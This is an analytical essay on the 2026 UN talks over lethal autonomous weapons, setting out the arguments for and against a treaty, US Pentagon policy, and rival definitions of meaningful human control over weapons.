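The expert group met for thirty days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text". On the last evening, 4 September 2026, the delegates "stopped the clock", meaning they treated the deadline as not yet passed so that they could keep meeting. They adopted the text early on 5 September. The text is not binding, but it is the first detailed description of an instrument on autonomous weapons that all the CCW parties, including Russia and the United States, have accepted.

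The text first describes which weapons it covers. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch explained this wording before it was adopted. The description depends on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, and the group rejected proposals to base it on the weapon's purpose or main function. A Patriot battery with an automatic mode could therefore be covered even if its crew normally fires by hand.

The text makes an exception for attacks on a specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular enemy formation that the attack's planners have themselves identified. If they choose only a class of objects, such as radars of a certain type, and the weapon finds the individual radar, the exception does not apply. This distinction is close to the one between a Javelin and a Harpy.

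According to In den Bosch's summary in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the rest of the text affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, sets out prohibitions and regulations, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. It also requires human judgement and control, a requirement the governments argued about until the end.

The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final version uses "control and human judgment". In the draft, "human" applies to both nouns, but in the final version it applies only to "judgment", so "control" might include control by software. According to another UN transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise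 the control. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could be a limit that a programmer set months before, which O'Connell would not count as involvement in the killing.

Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful". Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the wording to set no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Even most advocates of a treaty do not ask for constant control. But if the wording adds nothing to existing law, governments that think existing law is sufficient have conceded very little.

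Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and to keep only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures. On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted the paragraph. He explained, in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to cover transfers.

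Other cuts came in the final hours. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the laws of war, where earlier versions covered international law as a whole. The organisation says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, published by The Straits Times, that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement in particular. The following week, Austria told the other parties that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

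These cuts removed much of what the ICRC had asked for. In an August working paper, it had urged governments to keep the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, because this gave practical force to the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects. The July draft had already dropped the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and it had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC wanted both added so that the text would not "merely restate" the laws of war. The adopted text separates prohibitions from regulations, as France could still correctly say, but the prohibitions apply mainly to weapons and attacks that were already unlawful. The text therefore has the structure of the two-tier approach without its most important new rules.

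A stricter text would probably not have reached consensus, and In den Bosch defended this one as a basis for later work. Austria and Switzerland took a similar view, though both were disappointed with the result. France listed the subjects that remain open, including how states should review a weapon after modifying it and whether a weapon may change its own mission limits. A weapon that could extend its own search area could override the limit its commander had set on that area.

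### Who blocked what in November

A week after the experts finished, the CCW parties met to prepare for the November review conference. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India asked for more time to deliberate. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. China welcomed further rules within the CCW, without saying whether they should be binding, and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but was willing to settle for less.

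Austria replied that another round of discussion would not resolve the disagreements. Panama doubted that a group repeating ten years of debate was worth the expense, and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days if the parties gave it a mandate like the last one.

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the parties start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Guterres supported negotiations in a video message on the opening day, 16 November. The proposal failed, and in the early hours of 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

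The parties chose the verb deliberately. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, a Yeni Şafak article that relied on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference's Swiss president told reporters some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The parties moved forward, because the new mandate is for the instrument itself rather than elements of one. But they postponed deciding whether it will be binding, and in 2028 a single party will still be able to block a protocol.

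Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to start negotiations immediately, and repeated its proposal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

It is hard to tell exactly who blocked the seven states' proposal, because a delegation can object in private and join the consensus in public. RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, which fits their votes in October. Advocacy groups told the Associated Press that the obstruction in November came largely from Russia. After the September session, Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations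 (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Türkiye also belongs on the list, because its delegate said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

Something similar had happened at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the parties referred the subject back to the experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted. The United States said then that it preferred a non-binding text.

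### Negotiating outside the CCW

In 2021 a representative of Stop Killer Robots called the CCW conference a dead end. The campaign suggested that willing states agree on a treaty among themselves and then pressure the others, as supporters of the landmine ban had done. The General Assembly could start such a process by majority vote. Human Rights Watch argues that the Assembly is also a more inclusive forum. The New York meeting in 2025 discussed autonomous weapons in policing, which the CCW does not cover.

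Panama raised another possibility in September 2026, which would keep the talks within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations could therefore, in principle, call one over Russia's objection. Adopting a protocol would be harder, because the parties do that by consensus.

Even some governments that want a treaty are reluctant to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate, but called the CCW the most credible place for the talks and warned that moving them would deepen divisions. South Korea wants all the major states in the same process, and India opposes parallel sets of rules. Russia also calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and it benefits from keeping the talks in the CCW, where it can veto any result.

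A treaty among willing states could include the ban on targeting people, limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and apply to the police. Its members could agree on this without American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. A CCW protocol would not automatically bind them either, since each party decides separately whether to accept it. Supporters of keeping negotiations in the CCW therefore rely on the hope that governments that help write a protocol will be more willing to accept it.

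## The case against a new treaty

Opponents of a treaty make three separate claims. The first is that the laws of war already forbid every use of autonomous weapons that should be forbidden. The second is that machines may come to obey those laws better than soldiers do, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The third is that a country without these weapons would be vulnerable to countries that kept them. People can hold any of these claims without the others. For example, a lawyer who doubts that software will ever obey the laws of war better than a careful soldier may still think present law is enough.

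### Whether existing law forbids enough

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), start from two tests that international law applies to any weapon. The law bans weapons that nobody can aim at a specific target and weapons that by their nature cause needless suffering, such as a warhead full of glass that X-rays cannot find. A weapon does not fail either test just because it chooses its own target. A torpedo that finds a submarine by itself can still be accurate, and it wounds sailors no more cruelly than one a person steers.

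The duties of distinction and proportionality then apply each time somebody uses the weapon. A weapon that is poor at telling soldiers from civilians might be unlawful in a crowded town but lawful under the sea, where there are hardly any civilians. Anderson and Waxman imagine a robot that shoots at whoever is firing and cannot detect bystanders. In their view, an army that sent it into a city would be breaking existing law.

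Before adopting a new weapon, many governments must also determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this of member states. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews, and in the 1990s its lawyers rejected blinding lasers.

Anderson and Waxman doubt that negotiators could agree on where to draw a line. For example, a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town might point out a gunman and leave a soldier to decide whether to fire. The next version might fire unless the soldier stops it. A later one might fire without consulting the soldier, except when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a set level. Engineers would get from the first version to the last through many small changes, and a treaty based on one year's robot might not fit the next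 year's. Anderson and Waxman want governments to develop standards through their own weapons reviews, publish more about them, and let shared expectations form before writing binding rules. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has proposed an American-led manual on how the laws of war apply to these weapons.

The United States has long taken a similar view in Geneva. On 4 November 2026, twelve days before the review conference opened, it proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, which cites Newsweek. Russia also opposes new prohibitions. The positions of some European governments are less clear. According to the same newsletter, the Guardian listed France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement,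 while NPR counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France took a flexible position in September, which is consistent with either report.

The legal argument is very strong against a treaty that only repeats the ban on indiscriminate attacks. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons, which would outlaw some attacks that may be lawful today, such as sending an autonomous drone against enemy infantry in an empty desert. Anyone who calls existing law sufficient is saying that such an attack should stay legal. Asaro would forbid it because nobody has made a considered decision about those soldiers' lives. Anderson and Waxman reply that what matters morally is how reliably the attacker, human or machine, follows the law.

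Anderson and Waxman are less convincing on responsibility. The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known. If a weapon passed its tests and then mistook a funeral for a column of troops, perhaps nobody committed a crime. Anderson and Waxman would rely less on prosecuting individuals and more on holding the whole army or state responsible for how it reviews weapons and plans operations. They think it would be a mistake to give up weapons that spare civilians just to ensure that someone can always be put on trial. But holding an army or state responsible in this way requires outsiders to know how the army tested the weapon, and armies seldom tell them. Anderson and Waxman also urged the US government to resist its tendency toward secrecy.

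### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Anderson and Waxman prefer national rules to a treaty, and the Pentagon has had such rules since 2012 in Directive 3000.09. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the original's central requirement that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

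The directive supports this requirement with tests and approvals. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and it needs three senior approvals again before troops receive it. If developers later make substantial changes to its software, mission or targets, it may have to go through both reviews again.

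"Semi-autonomous" weapons do not need the senior review. Just Security, an online law journal, roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target objects. A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles would qualify. The directive does not cover mines or cyberweapons.

The directive's policy section does not say how much judgement is "appropriate". It sets no maximum search time or area. According to a comment Breaking Defense quoted when the update appeared, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. One officer might approve every target, while another decides only once, at launch, that a day-long search is acceptable. Both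 could say they had exercised appropriate judgement.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Defense Department official said it maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The policy section contains no such rule, and the exemption for supervised defences assumes that some weapons will fire without anyone approving each shot. The directive also does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, which would exclude much targeting software. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system.

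### Robots that could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. Arkin is a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and the US Army paid for part of his research. He assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them. Soldiers have always broken the laws of war, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect training to stop them, because combat exposes people to fear, grief and rage that they cannot always control. Engineers can build robots without these emotions. A robot can also hold its fire until it has identified a figure in a doorway. A soldier who waits that long may die, but an army can accept the loss of a robot.

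Arkin also expects robots to be better informed. They could carry radar that works through walls, and combine reports from many places faster than a person can. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to twist new information to fit what one already believes. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record any crimes they committed, and its presence might deter some of those crimes.

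Arkin concludes that robots need only do better than soldiers in the same circumstances, not be perfect. If they did better, fewer civilians would die, and armies might even have a duty to use them. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he points out that Human Rights Watch had treated the use of precision-guided bombs in cities as a moral imperative, yet wanted to ban autonomous robots before research had shown whether they could protect civilians better.

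Remote control would provide some of the same benefits. A remote operator is not in danger and can also wait before firing, and software can warn the operator about a child behind a wall. But the operator may still be angry or see only what he expects to see. Arkin cites press reports from 2010 that blamed American drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

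Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, which an Army mental health team carried out between August and October 2006. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, which meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property, when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone, which supports Arkin's view that emotion is part of the problem.

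Cooper, Newton and Yarvis report in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* that each unit's own mental health staff gave out the questionnaires. Some respondents may have kept quiet about serious acts, even though the survey was anonymous. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said troops who had hostile thoughts did not act on them by mistreating anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, admitted abusing civilians or damaging their property.

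The survey is good evidence that soldiers mistreat civilians, but weak evidence of how often they kill them unlawfully. Arkin also cites a 1975 study of American troops in Vietnam that addresses killing more directly. It found that all the men in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants, but these figures don't separate the men who only witnessed atrocities from those who took part in murder.

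The troops in the Iraq survey were also fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and Arkin does not propose to use these robots in that kind of war any time soon. He would limit autonomous weapons to intense wars between states and to narrow tasks such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. His argument conflicts most directly with the two-tier approach over these three tasks, because in each the robot might have to shoot at people, which the ICRC's proposed rule would forbid.

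### Turning the law into instructions

Critics often reply to Arkin that programmers cannot reduce the laws of war to instructions. Arkin acknowledged the difficulty of translating treaties into a form that a machine can use, telling fighters from civilians, and recognising people who are wounded or surrendering. His team had tested a prototype only in simulation. He expected robots to surpass soldiers in obeying the law, "but not soon and not easily".

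Proportionality may be the hardest rule to program. Anderson and Waxman describe a machine that would have to estimate the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage, compare them, and not fire if the harm was excessive. No legal rule sets how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, or how much that number changes when enemy tanks are about to cross it. Some military lawyers reason from earlier cases, and Gubrud thought a database might do much the same. Programmers would also have to decide how certain the machine must be before firing. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2013 that engineers were a long way from building such a system for places full of civilians.

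One suggestion is that early autonomous weapons could follow simple rules that are stricter than the law. For example, a weapon might hold its fire, or refer the decision to an operator, whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target. Engineers can test such a rule, but it fails if the sensor cannot detect people inside a building. It would also rule out many lawful attacks, so an army that was losing would be tempted to shorten the distance.

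Software has become far better at recognising objects since Arkin and Anderson and Waxman wrote. To test Arkin's prediction, researchers would need to compare how often autonomous weapons and soldiers attack the wrong target under similar conditions. Some of the most widely reported evidence from 2026 does not provide that comparison. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), but people still control most of those drones, and a count of enemy casualties does not show how many strikes hit the wrong target. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. American forces used AI to help identify targets in that war, so the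 strike raises questions about decision-support systems, but it does not measure the accuracy of autonomous weapons. The most useful figures would probably be armies' own test results, which they have good reason to keep secret.

Arkin only partly supports the case against a treaty. He called a ban premature, doubted that anyone could enforce it, and thought existing law appeared adequate. Yet he supported the moratorium that Christof Heyns proposed in 2013, and wrote that he was "not averse" to an outright ban.

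Anderson and Waxman were firmer in The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, calling it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knew what benefits it might bring. That is a good objection to the 2012 demand for a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons. It is a weaker objection to a two-tier treaty, under which armies could still develop autonomous weapons to attack tanks and missiles, and could use recognition software to stop a soldier from firing on a civilian.

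### Giving up a weapon that rivals keep

Suppose two armies would both prefer that neither had autonomous drones, but each jams the other's radio links. If only one army requires a person to approve every strike, its drones become useless when the signal drops, while the enemy's drones keep attacking. Each army therefore has a reason to build autonomous drones, whatever it expects the other to do.

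Anderson and Waxman add that reckless states have an advantage because a weapon that ignores civilians is easier and cheaper to build than one that can operate lawfully among them. They expected the states most interested in autonomous weapons to be the least willing to accept limits. Careful states would then need faster automatic defences against weapons they would not use themselves.

American officials make the same argument. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump accused competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gave no examples and named no country. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy must consider what adversaries are doing, because the United States will have to respond to their new capabilities. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth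 announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces. It would be the first new American military command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times. A Pentagon memo of 3 December set next October as the target for establishing it, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described its support in Congress as shaky.

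The fear of rivals is a better argument for some weapons than for others. A country threatened by swarms of enemy drones needs guns that can shoot them down, which the ICRC's proposal would allow. The country does not obviously need drones that hunt people, even if the enemy has them. The argument is stronger for offensive weapons that must work despite jamming, especially against fighters in ordinary trucks, which the ICRC would not let an autonomous weapon attack. A state that followed this rule could be at a disadvantage against one that broke it, and the danger is greater if nobody can verify compliance.

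The argument that Russia or China would ignore a treaty is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. If they would ignore a treaty, they might also ignore the rules of distinction and proportionality, and existing law would not protect anyone from their weapons either. Anderson and Waxman reply that shared standards still make using unlawful weapons more politically damaging. Advocates of a treaty make nearly the same argument when they point to the stigma on landmines.

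### American policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026, nearly five months before the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, Hegseth sent out a memo that called for an "AI-first" force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A company that agreed could not forbid a lawful use, even if it thought its model was too unreliable for the job. The memo thus applied to the Pentagon's contracts the view that existing law is sufficient.

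Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links the dispute to Trump's June order, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on.

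The same order, dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy. The Pentagon may have changed its practice without announcing it, and the order called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

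The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a version of this in June. Its draft defence bill would write the senior review into law and require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet the bill endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and NOTUS notes that it does not specify what human judgement would involve. The House committee's shorter draft leaves more to the Pentagon.

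The Senate draft would create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the evidence needed to support Arkin's argument. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

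## How "too far" could be defined

The Pentagon's directive leaves open how much human judgement is "appropriate". A treaty against removing people too far from decisions to kill would have to be more specific, or each government could sign it and carry on as before. Negotiators would need to agree on what kind of distance they meant, such as the hours between an officer's decision and a strike, or how little the officer knows about the person the strike kills.

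### Six things a treaty could limit

O'Connell would limit the time between the last human decision and the strike. Such a rule has to specify what counts as a decision. Suppose a crew switches on a ship's gun at dawn, and it fires at dusk while a supervisor watches the screen. The interval is about twelve hours if measured from when the crew switched the gun on, but close to zero if the supervisor's choice not to intervene counts as a decision. A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by measuring from the last time somebody judged that an attack on the target, or on that kind of target in that place, would be lawful.

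Negotiators could also limit the area in which a weapon may search for targets, since no commander can know about everyone in a large area. The right limit would depend on the place. Article 36 (2016), a paper by the British campaign group of that name, notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller area on land.

A treaty could cap the number of strikes that follow from one decision. An officer who approves forty strikes separately has forty chances to notice a mistake, but only one chance when launching forty drones at once. Russell's fear that a few people could kill thousands is mainly about this number.

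Another possible rule is that a person must have seen the particular target, not just a description of its class. Seeing would have to include seeing through instruments. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre 2015) counts this as human control. An operator can also see a target and misunderstand it. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018) describes a man firing a rifle who could be mistaken for an enemy until somebody looks around and notices the wolf hunting his goats.

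The target profile determines what a weapon will attack, whatever its commander intended. A profile for pick-up trucks would also match many civilian trucks. A treaty could list what profiles may cover, as the Red Cross proposal does by limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

A treaty could also require that a person be able to stop an attack after launch. That person would need a working link to the weapon and enough time to use it. Jamming can cut the link, and a very fast weapon leaves no time.

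A strict limit on one of these can make up for a loose limit on another. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two, near where the crew aimed. Much more can change while a drone flies for two hours, so being able to recall it matters more.

### Control over each attack

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in response to a contradiction in British policy. That March a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire by itself, and that this would be legal if the system assessed the rules properly. Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* (2013)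 that somebody always sets some of the parameters of such a mission, and that this alone is not enough control.

The group wanted meaningful human control over every individual attack, and listed three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need "adequate contextual information on the target area". They must also know the aim of the mission, the reason for treating each object as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
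- **Action.** Starting the attack must take "a positive action by a human operator".
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

This definition mainly limits the number of strikes per decision. One attack may include several objects, such as the tanks in a column, but control is no longer meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. The duty to know why an object is a target also comes close to a duty to have seen it. The definition sets no limit in minutes or square kilometres.

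A government could get around a rule requiring a human decision for each attack by stretching the word "attack". If an army calls two hours of searching across a whole district a single attack, one decision covers everything the weapon does. Article 36 addressed this danger in 2016, arguing that the laws of war address people, not machines. The people who plan or decide on an attack must judge whether the particular target is military in the circumstances at the time, and must be able to cancel the attack. A machine therefore cannot go from one attack to the next until a person has made a new judgement.

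Article 36 then expanded the definition to four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place. The other two elements are accountability and "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention". The group also explained that in places of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer operation always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. Negotiators could use this to rank two missions, but not to decide which missions to forbid.

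The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed stricter minimum standards in May 2014. The commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to react to anything that has changed since the planning. Somebody must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and who else might be hurt. There must also be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. Taken literally, these standards require a person to follow the target until the weapon strikes it.

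Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's directive, and Scharre thought this unrealistic. People have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, they wrote, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. They looked at how armed forces already control their weapons, in settings that ranged from soldiers storming a building to crews launching missiles at sea. They concluded that meaningful human control has three elements:

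1. People make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the training of its operators, ensure "effective control over the use of the weapon".

This excludes a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing about what the weapon will hit. But the three elements put no fixed limit on any of the six measures. How long or how far a weapon may search depends on whether its commander still knows enough to judge the attack lawful.

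Horowitz and Scharre's comparison with the catapult is less helpful for weapons that search, though they are right that a treaty outlawing the catapult would get nowhere. A rock lands where somebody threw it, seconds later, so it seldom matters that nobody can recall it. A drone may fly for hours before it finds anything. In *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, McFarland (2022) uses the laws of war to derive a different minimum. He thinks attackers need enough information and "sufficient ability to affect the behaviour of the weapon as required by changing circumstances". On that view, the more that might change during a flight, the stronger the case for a way to intervene.

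### Different levels for different weapons

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who co-founded ICRAC, classifies weapons by what they leave for a person to do. His scale has five levels:

1. A person "deliberates about a target before initiating any attack".
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person "chooses which to attack".
3. Software picks the target, but a person "must approve before attack".
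4. Software picks the target, and a person "has restricted time to veto".
5. Software picks the target and attacks "without human involvement".

Sharkey calls level 1 "the ideal". The scale is based on whether a person has chosen the particular target and, at level 4, whether a person can stop the attack. It leaves out area and the delay between approval and strike. At level 3, an officer could approve a target on Monday for a weapon that strikes it on Thursday. The scale also gives the same rank to a missile defence system and a drone that hunts people if neither needs anyone's approval.

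Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, turned the scale into a treaty proposal. They think most definitions fail by applying one formula to every weapon. Under the "wider loop" approach, which the Dutch government favoured, commanders exercise control when they plan a mission. This can work for a bunker that planners have already located on a map, but it works badly for a drone that looks for targets of opportunity among civilians. Strict uniform rules, on the other hand, might ban missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

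Their default is level 1 or 2, where a person chooses each target. States could agree on exceptions for specific weapons and uses, depending on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Level 3, approval by a person, could be enough for targets that planners had already selected, since the operator would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. Level 3 would also be the minimum for attacks on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, as in some deserts and on the high seas, because someone would still need to check whether anyone was wounded or surrendering. Level 4 could be enough to defend ships, vehicles or bases with people in them, and Phalanx is one of their examples. They would never accept level 5. They count a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm as a reason for more human control.

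The default allows one strike per decision and requires that a person has seen the target. The proposal gives no figures for time or area, though it treats a long search as a reason to be stricter. Its main difficulty is political, because governments would have to negotiate every exception and might have to start again when somebody invents a new weapon. The strict default would give military powers a reason to negotiate, since they would be left at level 1 or 2 if they failed to agree, but it could also lead them to stay out of the treaty.

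Amoroso and Tamburrini also changed Sharkey's level 4. In their version, a supervisor "retains the power to override [the weapon's] choices and abort the attack". A gun whose operator has half a second to overrule it could fit both descriptions, but only Sharkey's includes the limit on time.

### Existing law as a floor

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that a requirement of human control could be useful, but wants to restrict how people interpret it. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she proposes the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions as an "interpretative floor", meaning that no definition of control may weaken the protection those duties already give. The floor does not set a minimum amount of control. She would reject any definition that put human control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

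Her example is a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. If the law required full awareness of the target area and a way to abort, the commander might have to send the bomber. This would endanger the crew, and could endanger people on the ground if the bomber was less accurate.

Crootof's floor therefore limits none of the six measures. It is a test for definitions of control, and its result is unclear when soldiers and civilians have opposite interests. For example, her wording does not settle whether she would reject a rule that made soldiers wait before firing, which might put them at greater risk but make civilians safer. She also doubts that human control would guarantee accountability, which Article 36 counts as part of control. A well-trained operator might make an informed decision to launch a well-tested weapon that then does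 something terrible. Nobody would have acted wilfully, so nobody would be guilty under current international criminal law.

Human Rights Watch describes possible limits in more detail than the others do. The treaty elements it set out in 2020 divide meaningful human control into three components, none of which it considers sufficient alone. First, the operator must understand the surroundings and the weapon, including what the weapon might identify as a target, and must have enough time to deliberate before making a decision. Second, the technology should be predictable and reliable, give the operator relevant information and let a person intervene after activation. Third, operational rules could restrict the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force, how long the weapon operates, the size and nature of the area, and the types of target.

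This covers time, area, target profiles and the ability to stop an attack. It does not mention the number of strikes per decision, which the Red Cross would limit, or require a person to have seen the particular target. Negotiators would have to supply all the figures. The organisation would ban outright any weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, such as systems whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. It would also ban weapons whose target profiles represent people. Its proposed general duty to keep control over "the use of force" would apply to police as well as armies, and to software that armies use earlier in the targeting process.

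### Four attacks

Four simple attacks show where these definitions disagree. All the numbers are illustrative.

In the first attack, an operator sees a parked military vehicle 2 km away through a drone's camera and locks the drone onto it. At 100 km/h, the drone arrives in 72 seconds. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 100 metres in that time, so an operator who has checked the ground for a little over 100 metres around the vehicle has a fair idea of who on foot could be beside it when the drone hits. The operator can be less sure if the vehicle is moving. At 50 km/h, it would travel a kilometre in that time, perhaps into a crowded street.

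In the second attack, a drone searches 100 square kilometres for up to two hours and strikes the first military truck it recognises. In two hours the same walker could cover 10 km, which is the full width of the search area if that area is a square. A person who was outside the area at launch could therefore be standing beside the truck when the drone finds it. A walker could reach the truck in two hours from anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, compared with 0.03 square kilometres in 72 seconds. The circle is 10,000 times as large because the time is 100 times as long and the area grows with the square of the time.

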